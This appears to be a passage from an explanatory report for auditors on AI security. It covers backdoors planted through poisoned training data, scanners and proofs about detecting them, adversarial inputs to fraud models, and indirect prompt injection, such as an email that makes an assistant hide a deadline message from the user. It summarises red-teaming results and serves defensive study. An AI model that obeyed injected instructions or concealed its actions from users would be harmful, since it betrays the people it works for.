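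Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it met the phrase. To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. For n tokens to which a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

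A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The table shows the results for 250 documents, with the final column read from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity near the end of training |
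|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Over 400 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. The backdoor also appeared after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between those documents.

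A percentage cap on unverified data may therefore be the wrong kind of limit for an owner to set. A 0.01% cap would allow 26 million tokens of unverified text into the largest training set, about 60 times the 420,000 tokens in the poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues then tested a second behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from a halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The backdoor slowly weakened when the team stopped adding poisoned examples and trained on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

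A different kind of clean training, using about 2,000 German questions with English answers, worked much better and reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. But these examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may have no such examples.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the language switch work more than 80% of the time, whether the set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number needed depends on the training settings. In sets of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut it from 90 to 20. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat 250, or any other count, as a safety limit.

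The main experiment tested only a simple, low-stakes behaviour, producing gibberish, and Anthropic acknowledges that more harmful behaviours may follow a different pattern. The largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in today's largest models, which are far bigger.

### Does more harmful behaviour need more poison?

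Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an AI agent issue a command that runs an attacker's program on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data.

The backdoor survived, and it was strongest when the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request. With that trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest agent's figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did as well as clean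 agents on tests of ordinary ability.

However, a share of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. They trained only one model this way. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250-document study, but had a far weaker effect. The experiments differ in behaviour, trigger, model and later training, so we can't tell which of these made the attack harder. Hu and colleagues also used the same amount of text for every model size, so their results can't be used to determine whether harmful behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share.

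Poisoned data can also do harm without a backdoor. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack that placed medical misinformation in a model's training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, poisoning 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. Results on standard language tests did not change, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed the problem.

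*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI, whatever the size of the dataset. The DNA experiments give reason to doubt that this holds for every kind of model. The review also estimates that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect such an attack, but this estimate is based on hypothetical scenarios rather than recorded incidents.

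If the aim is general damage, the share of poisoned data still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of poison, ε, and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results approximately followed:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

If C and a stayed fixed, an attacker would need ten times as much poison to do the same damage to a dataset ten times as large. In practice, C and a vary with model size and training length. The difference from backdoors makes sense because clean text contradicts general errors but rarely contains a backdoor's trigger.

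### Points of entry

Poisoning the web became a practical concern in 2023, when Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could tamper with training data by buying expired web addresses that published datasets still pointed to, or by editing Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examined less prominent pages and estimated how often a comment posted on one would end up in training data. It found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived developers' filters for poor text. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that a planted comment would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages.

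At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but their simulation left out any protections websites have against it. The 250 comments are also not equivalent to the 250 poisoned documents in the earlier study, because the comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

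The effect of such comments may not last either. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one brand over another. With 0.1% poison, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the difference to 2.6 points.

People who supply labels or feedback can poison training data more directly. Developers often train assistants on ratings from users or hired reviewers, who could reward bad answers. Contractors who write or label examples could also poison the data, although Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of this has been studied less. Abtahi and colleagues point to hospital radiology technicians and records staff, who add data as part of their normal work. An auditor should therefore ask who can add or change training examples, including people with legitimate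 access.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to review, but an attacker also needs fewer examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers adapters, small sets of extra parameters that fit a model to a new task. Poisoning a model with 7 billion parameters took fewer examples than poisoning one with 1.5 billion. The experiments with the larger model used at most 50 poisoned examples, although some results come from a single run.

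A company that downloads a pretrained model may receive a backdoor without handling the poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned the model or gave it further safety training. Checking the company's own training data would not reveal them, so the auditor also needs evidence about the model's origin.

The last route is the collection of documents that a generative system searches while answering. If someone changes the refund limit in a shop's policy document from €50 to €500, the shop's assistant may promise customers the wrong amount. One altered document can be enough if the system retrieves it. Restoring the document fixes the problem without retraining, whereas a poisoned model may need to be retrained on clean data.

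The draft standard prEN 18282 counts malicious instructions in retrieved documents as data poisoning, while Vassilev and colleagues treat them as a form of prompt injection. An auditor of a system that retrieves documents should examine the document collection early. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, hidden instructions in retrieved content are often a more pressing risk for medical tools in use than poisoned training data.

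### Poisonings on record

Vassilev and colleagues list three real-world cases, and the evidence for them varies:

- **Tay.** Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after users had corrupted its behaviour. The failure was public, so nobody disputes that it happened. But public replies alone cannot establish how much the model had learned from users and how much it was simply repeating.
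- **Gmail's spam filter.** At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several large attempts to mislead the filter, so that later malicious emails would get through. This is evidence of deliberate attempts, but Vassilev and colleagues give no figures for how far the filter's accuracy fell.
- **VirusTotal.** Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment) through a popular virus-sharing platform, which led to wrong classifications of that family. The case comes from a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. The summary does not identify the attacker.

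To confirm a poisoning, a strict auditor would want someone to have traced the model's errors to particular training records and shown that retraining without those records removed the errors. Vassilev and colleagues report no such test for any of the three documented incidents they list, so none is a fully confirmed poisoning by that standard.

The list dates from March 2025 and is not exhaustive. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, which gave outsiders a way to influence them. None of the cases involved a known backdoor or poisoned web pages in a language model's pretraining data, so the evidence for those attacks still comes from experiments.

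## What evidence can show that a model was not poisoned?

Good test results are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose the trigger occurs in one ordinary input per million. The chance that a random test of 10,000 inputs contains it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, the model agrees with the user whenever the question begins with a certain two-word phrase. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly, as before, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the fault. The tester would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of including the phrase. Even then, the few wrong answers it caused would be hard to tell from the model's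 ordinary mistakes.

An auditor therefore needs other evidence, which can come from records of how the owner built the model and from tests designed to find poison.

### Records of data and labels

In EN 304 223, ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all". Provision 5.2.4-2 therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it in the model. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection.

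These details matter once someone reports an attack. Suppose a website's owner announces that an intruder altered its pages between 3 and 5 March. A developer who recorded collection times can check whether any pages were copied on those days, remove them and retrain, while one who recorded only addresses has to treat every page from the site as suspect. Both developers may comply with the standard's requirements, because recording the date and time is only recommended.

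The invented bank's model learns from disputes instead of web pages, so the bank needs a different record. A log should show which dispute or investigator each label came from, when it was added, and every later change, including the account that made it. An auditor can trace a sample of labels back to their disputes and compare the training set's totals with the log's. If the training set contains 9,400 fraud labels for a month but the log accounts for only 9,250, then 150 labels arrived by some other route. The people who can change labels must not be able to edit the log.

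A false dispute would still pass these checks. But the log also lets the bank count disputes by shop and by age of account, and a count by shop would reveal the jump that the dishonest shopkeeper caused in the earlier example.

### What a hash proves

Changing even one parameter in a model file changes its cryptographic hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash using a modern hash function. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release hashes for model components they make available to others. If the bank downloads a model and computes the same hash that the developer published, it has the file that the developer hashed.

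A matching hash does not prove that the file was clean to begin with. If the training data was poisoned, the poisoned model's hash can still match. Timing matters because a hash can reveal only changes made after it was taken. If the bank hashes its disputes on arrival and again just before training, matching values show that nobody changed them in between. A single hash taken just before training would not reveal earlier tampering.

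The hash also has to come from somewhere the attacker does not control. Someone who can replace a model on a download page can probably replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature makes this harder because the developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. That person may have stolen the key, or may be a developer who did not know that the model's data was poisoned.

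A bill of materials lists the parts of a system, such as its datasets, pretrained models and software packages, with their versions and suppliers. It cannot show that any part is clean, but when a supplier reports a poisoned dataset, the owner can use the list to quickly find every model that used that dataset. ETSI requires an inventory of assets and their dependencies (5.2.1-1) but not a bill of materials, though its references include guidance on software bills of materials from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. An auditor can check that each listed file exists with the right hash, and search the training server for files that the list omits.

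Hashes identify the dataset and the finished model, but they don't show that the model was trained on that dataset. Retraining would not reproduce the model exactly, so the auditor has to rely on the training job's log, which should record both hashes, and on evidence that staff could not alter the log.

### Filtering the data

Filters search a dataset for examples that look out of place. ETSI requires developers to check and sanitise data, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback (5.2.1-4.1), but it sets no minimum detection rate.

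*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of filter on data for fine-tuning language models. The first flags examples containing words that are unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset. The second asks a language model to judge the examples. The paper tested both on a well-known attack that inserts an odd word and on a new kind of poison whose text looks harmless. The table gives the share of examples each filter flagged.

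| Examples | Word-frequency filter | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Poison with an odd word | 100% | 100% |
| Other examples in the same dataset | 0% | 6.0% |
| Harmless-looking poison | 4.1% to 5.4% | 0.1% to 5.8% |
| A separate clean dataset | 3.6% | 7.8% |

Both filters worked very well against the old attack, but they flagged the new attack's poisoned examples about as rarely as clean ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning. The judge failed even when the researchers gave it a description of how the attack worked. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that act on the data, including one that paraphrased every answer, and none stopped the attack consistently.

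The attack has limits. The main experiments poisoned every example in the dataset, and the attack's success depended on the share poisoned, unlike that of the backdoors in the 250-document study. A stranger posting a few comments could hardly poison so much of a dataset, but a supplier of a complete fine-tuning set could. The planted trait was only a liking for a particular person, country or religion, and the researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything. The study still shows that a defence's success against familiar kinds of poisoning is poor evidence that it will work against an unfamiliar kind.

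Even a filter that works leaves many examples to review. Suppose 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter catches them all but also flags 6% of the clean ones. Only 4% of the 6,235 flagged examples are then poisoned. If staff delete everything flagged, they may remove the unusual but genuine cases that are most useful for training a fraud model. The auditor should ask what happened to the flagged examples as well as how many there were.

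### Planting poison as a test

An auditor can test a filter the same way as a drift monitor, by planting harmless examples of poison in a separate copy of the training pipeline. The examples should match attacks in the owner's threat model. If the auditor plants 60 examples and the filter catches them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar examples. The results in the table show why this confidence doesn't extend to other kinds of poison.

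The test can continue after the alarm. Staff should isolate the source, determine whether any live model was trained on its data, and be able to return to an earlier version. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state" (5.2.1-3.1), and the auditor should ask why the owner considers that version good.

### Comparing two models

If the bank suspects one source of training data, it can train the model with and without that source and compare the results. Training runs differ slightly by chance, so the bank needs several runs of each kind. Suppose ten models trained with disputes from newly opened accounts flag about 9% of one shop's payments, while ten trained without those disputes flag about 2%. The disputes caused the difference, but investigators still have to find out whether they were false or the shop really had a wave of fraud.

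This is affordable for a fraud model but usually far too expensive for a large language model. It also requires the auditor to already suspect particular data. If the difference between the two sets of models is a backdoor, they will behave alike unless the test payments contain the trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a comparison that does not need the training data. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation does not learn the hidden behaviour. They then look for prompts on which the two models' activity still differs. It also differs on prompts about subjects close to the trigger, so an auditor does not have to guess the trigger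 exactly.

For all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, the method ranked relevant prompts much higher than chance would. But they had chosen a few groups of prompts in the pool for their closeness to triggers, which an auditor could not do. The method also produces a ranked list for a person to interpret instead of a verdict, and it depends on the reference model being clean.

### Scanning a finished model

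A backdoor scanner examines a model without knowing the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects the model's output under 510 different settings. It searches the output for recurring strings, then scores each string by how it affects the model's internal attention and whether it makes the answers unusually predictable. Finally, it adds the best-scoring strings to ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

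The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. *TokenScanner* (2026) offers a better test of false alarms, using adapters for image-generating models. Its scanner flagged none of 120 clean adapters for each type of attack. The developers had trained the clean and backdoored adapters with the same settings, so the scanner could not have told them apart by those settings.

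Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two scanners published in 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, on backdoors with a fixed response. Both detected fewer backdoors than their original papers had reported.

| Backdoored model | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
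| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The comparison comes from the developers of a competing scanner, who tested mostly on backdoors they had planted themselves. But it shows that a scanner's detection rate on one family of models is a poor predictor of its rate on another. An auditor should ask for results on models like the one being audited.

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so a company that can only access a model through a provider's interface cannot use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also relies on memorisation that may be faint. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of it in one of their own backdoored models.

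Some detectors instead check a model's answers while it is in use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports that one such detector had 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms. Its errors were therefore all missed backdoor responses, so if half the test cases contained the trigger, it missed 15% of them. The test used only one backdoored model.

The broadest trial of detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes four detectors that perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. That is a small sample,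 and in a separate round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors hardly affected detection. The finding still matters for fraud detection, because a thief with many stolen cards may accept a trigger that works one time in three.

A positive scan does not prove an attack either. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that detectors sometimes flag them. An attacker could exploit such a weakness even though nobody planted it.

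Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as any text implying that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners will not solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are infeasible to detect if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

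Let h be an honestly trained model, h̃ the backdoored one, and D any test that runs in a feasible time and returns 1 when it concludes that a model is backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test:

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is negligibly small. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false-alarm rate. A scanner that caught 90% of these backdoors would therefore also flag about 90% of clean models.

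The proof comes in two versions, which protect the backdoor against different testers:

- **A tester who can only submit inputs.** This version works for any model. The backdoored model checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid digital signature, which only someone with the key can produce. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof does not promise that the signature check will stay hidden from someone who examines the parameters.
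- **A tester who also sees the parameters and training data.** Goldwasser and colleagues proved this much stronger result only for particular learning methods, including a simple kind of neural network with one hidden layer. It does not establish that the same is possible for today's large models.

Both versions assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice and that the attacker trains the model. In the second version, the attacker uses the agreed data and training method but tampers with the random numbers used in training. A customer who files false disputes controls neither the training nor its random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoned data alone could produce an undetectable backdoor of the second kind.

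*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers who can influence training only through labels. If the rule that decides which inputs are triggers is too hard for any efficient program to learn from labelled examples, the model cannot learn it from poisoned labels either, because training is itself an efficient program. If the model can learn the rule, so can a defender who has the model's files and as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

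This is less useful to an auditor than it appears, because the defender needs example inputs containing the trigger. Kaneko also addresses reconstructing a trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

The two proofs make it important to know who controlled the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer carried out the agreed computation. Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training. More simply, the bank could choose and record the random seed, the number from which training software generates its random choices. The record doesn't prove that the trainer used the seed, but an auditor can check who chose it and when.

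### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the same researchers later argued that a defender may not need to detect a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare defending without detection to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n, so that totals wrap around at n as hours do on a clock. The program gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and relies on the identity:

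x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

The user asks the program to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two answers. An attacker who corrupted the program's answer for x and y gains nothing, because the program receives random-looking numbers instead. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time (1 − 3 × 0.15), so repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

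The method works because addition has a simple structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose true answers are close to certain functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. The condition applies to the task, not the model, so the defender does not have to trust the model's developer. But a bank cannot assume that fraud follows such a function, and the proofs do not cover a customer-service assistant's replies. For ordinary neural networks, Reese and colleagues report that existing repairs can weaken a backdoor but cannot guarantee its removal.

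### The statement an auditor can support

No available record or test would justify the statement that a model is free of poison. An auditor can instead report on how well the owner controlled what went into the model. If the evidence supported it, the bank's auditor could write:

> From January to December, the bank recorded the origin of the data and labels in every training set, restricted and logged changes to them, and released only models whose hashes matched the approved files. Its filter detected all 60 planted examples of the three kinds of poisoning named in its threat model.

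Each part of this statement refers to something the auditor can inspect or repeat. The auditor could add a clean result from a scanner, along with the scanner's name and its measured detection and false-alarm rates on similar models. If the bank had started from a downloaded model whose training records it had never seen, the statement would also have to exclude from its scope everything that happened to that model before the download.

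## How do crafted inputs make a working model err?

An adversarial attack can succeed even if a model has clean training data and good test results. How easily an attacker can find an input that causes an error depends on how the model computes its answer, what the attacker knows about the model and which parts of the input the attacker can change.

### Many small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results:

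score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker wants a lower score and can change every feature by at most ε. The best choice is to lower each feature that has a positive weight and raise each one that has a negative weight. The score then falls by:

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 400 features, weights of 0.05 in size and ε = 0.1, each feature changes the score by at most 0.005, but together they can change it by 400 × 0.005 = 2. In a logistic regression, lowering the score from 1 to −1 would cut the estimated probability of fraud from 73% to 27%.

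Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.005 × √400 = 0.1, a twentieth as much. Adding random noise to the inputs is therefore a poor test of how the model will handle crafted ones.

A neural network is not linear, but over short distances its score changes almost as if it were. The slope of the score with respect to each feature then plays the part of the weight:

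f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ) δᵢ

The slopes differ from one input to the next, so the attacker may have to recalculate them after each small step. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 features, so changes too faint for a person to see can add up to a large effect.

Vassilev and colleagues date the first attacks of this kind on linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found how to use gradients to fool models, including neural networks. Researchers later used printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition and stickers to fool a road-sign classifier.

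Researchers disagree about why such inputs exist. One explanation, based on the arithmetic above, is that models respond almost linearly to small changes in a great many features. Another is that models rely on "non-robust" features, which are patterns that help predict the right answer but that people don't notice and small changes can reverse. On this view, the model has learned something true about its data, so it can test well and still be easy to attack.

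The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the main problem is the model's arithmetic, a different kind of model might resist attacks without losing much accuracy. If the main problem is non-robust features, a model that ignores them loses useful information. Vassilev and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy, which fits the second explanation better.

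### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can calculate the slopes directly. Few outsiders have this access unless the owner uses a model that anyone can download, but testers assume it to see how the system would perform in the worst case. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model or the features it uses.

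A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. If the system returns a score, the attacker can estimate the slopes by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. If it returns only a decision, such as "approved" or "declined", the attacker has to search for where the decision changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A thousand queries would be 0.1% of the invented bank's monthly payments, too few to stand out in the totals if the thieves spread them over many cards.

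Limiting queries to a model doesn't stop an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute. The attacker trains the substitute on similar data, finds inputs that fool it and tries them on the target. These inputs often fool the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Success also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Researchers used this method to get past Proofpoint's email protection system. Keeping a model's parameters secret is still worthwhile, but an auditor shouldn't accept secrecy as the only control.

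### What a thief can change

Someone attacking an image classifier can alter every pixel but usually has to keep the picture looking the same. A thief using a stolen card can't change most of the fraud model's inputs but can change the few others a great deal.

| Input to the fraud model | Can the thief change it? | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | A smaller payment brings in less |
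| Time of payment | Yes | Waiting gives the owner time to cancel the card |
| Type of shop | Yes | Some shops sell nothing worth reselling |
| Payments in the past 24 hours | Only upwards | Every extra attempt adds one |
| Age of the account | No | |
| Customer's earlier spending | No | |

A thief who can change only a few features can make larger changes to them. In the linear example, changing three of the 400 features by 0.1 each would move the score by just 0.015. But if every €200 adds 0.5 to the score, cutting a payment from €900 to €100 lowers it by 2, as much as changing all 400 features by 0.1 each.

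The thief now gets €100 instead of €900. Nine such payments would add up to €900, but they would also raise the count of recent payments, which may push the score up again. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies of network security in which attacks designed for images produced impossible inputs because they ignored such links between features. An auditor should therefore ask whether a test used payments that a real thief could make. Measuring the money lost as well as the number of frauds missed is also useful, since a model that forces thieves to steal in small amounts has limited the damage.

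Thieves can also make small payments to learn which kinds of purchase the bank approves, and the cardholder may not notice a charge of €2. If the decision depended only on the amount, with a limit somewhere below €1,000, ten attempts would be enough to find that limit to the nearest euro. The search takes longer when the decision uses more inputs, and a declined payment may lead the bank to block the card. Capping the number of attempts per card does little against a gang with hundreds of cards.

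Real attackers have also evaded models without any calculation. In the second half of 2020, the American identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Many were aimed at getting unemployment benefits. The figure covers only the attempts the company noticed.

### Prompt injection

Attackers can give a language model instructions in plain words, so they rarely need to calculate gradients. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in material the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a source code file.

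In an example from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message, which looks like marketing, contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The final answer contains no trace of the attack, so an auditor would need the log of what the assistant read and did.

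The weakness comes from how a language model receives its input. The software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates the probability of each next token from everything before it:

p(next token | all earlier tokens)

Developers place markers between the parts of the input and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens in the same sequence. Training makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in an email, but does not rule it out.

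Database programmers had a similar problem when customers typed commands into forms meant for names and addresses. They solved it by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because some requests require following them, such as "reply to this email and send what she asks for". Whether it should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the model has to infer both from the text.

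The harm an injection does depends on what the system is allowed to do. Suppose an injected instruction in a customer's email causes an assistant to grant a €500 refund. If the assistant only drafts replies, an employee may catch the bad draft, but if it can issue refunds, it has already paid out the money.

### From demonstrations to crime

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI disclosed that injected instructions had made the chatbot Grok leak full chat histories. *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes the attack as "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to click on anything. Confidentiality cannot be restored once a stranger has read the conversations. Adversa AI sells security tests, so it benefits from publicity for such flaws, and its discovery of the leak does not prove that criminals used it.

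Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and one attack poisoned an agent's memory. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may act on a planted instruction long after reading the document that contained it, so an auditor should ask for the stored memory as well as the day's log.

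Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. This evidence makes the threat more plausible but doesn't show how often such attacks succeed against companies.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Dziemian and colleagues report on a large public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in the data of 13 models, across 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack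 strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. However, attacks that caused harm but left a clue in the agent's answer generally did not count, even though they would still harm a company.

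Even a low success rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63%. In the competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Real attempts are not independent, however, as figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 show. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate would reach 86% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, presumably because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and always failed in others. Safeguards reduced the rate after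 200 attempts to 57.1%. An auditor should therefore ask for the rate measured after many attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

No attack succeeded against the same model in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts and without safeguards. A company that uses a model to operate web pages can't rely on that coding result.

An attacker who learns from each failure does far better than one who repeats a standard text. *IterInject* (2026) tested an automated attacker that used feedback to rewrite its injections. In 248 cases per model, it eventually succeeded in 35% with GLM-5.1, 60% with MiniMax-M2.7, 65% with Qwen3.5-27B and 96% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Overall, it succeeded in 635 of 992 cases (64%). The starting texts alone succeeded in only 19, so a tester who tried only those would have reported a success rate of about 2%.

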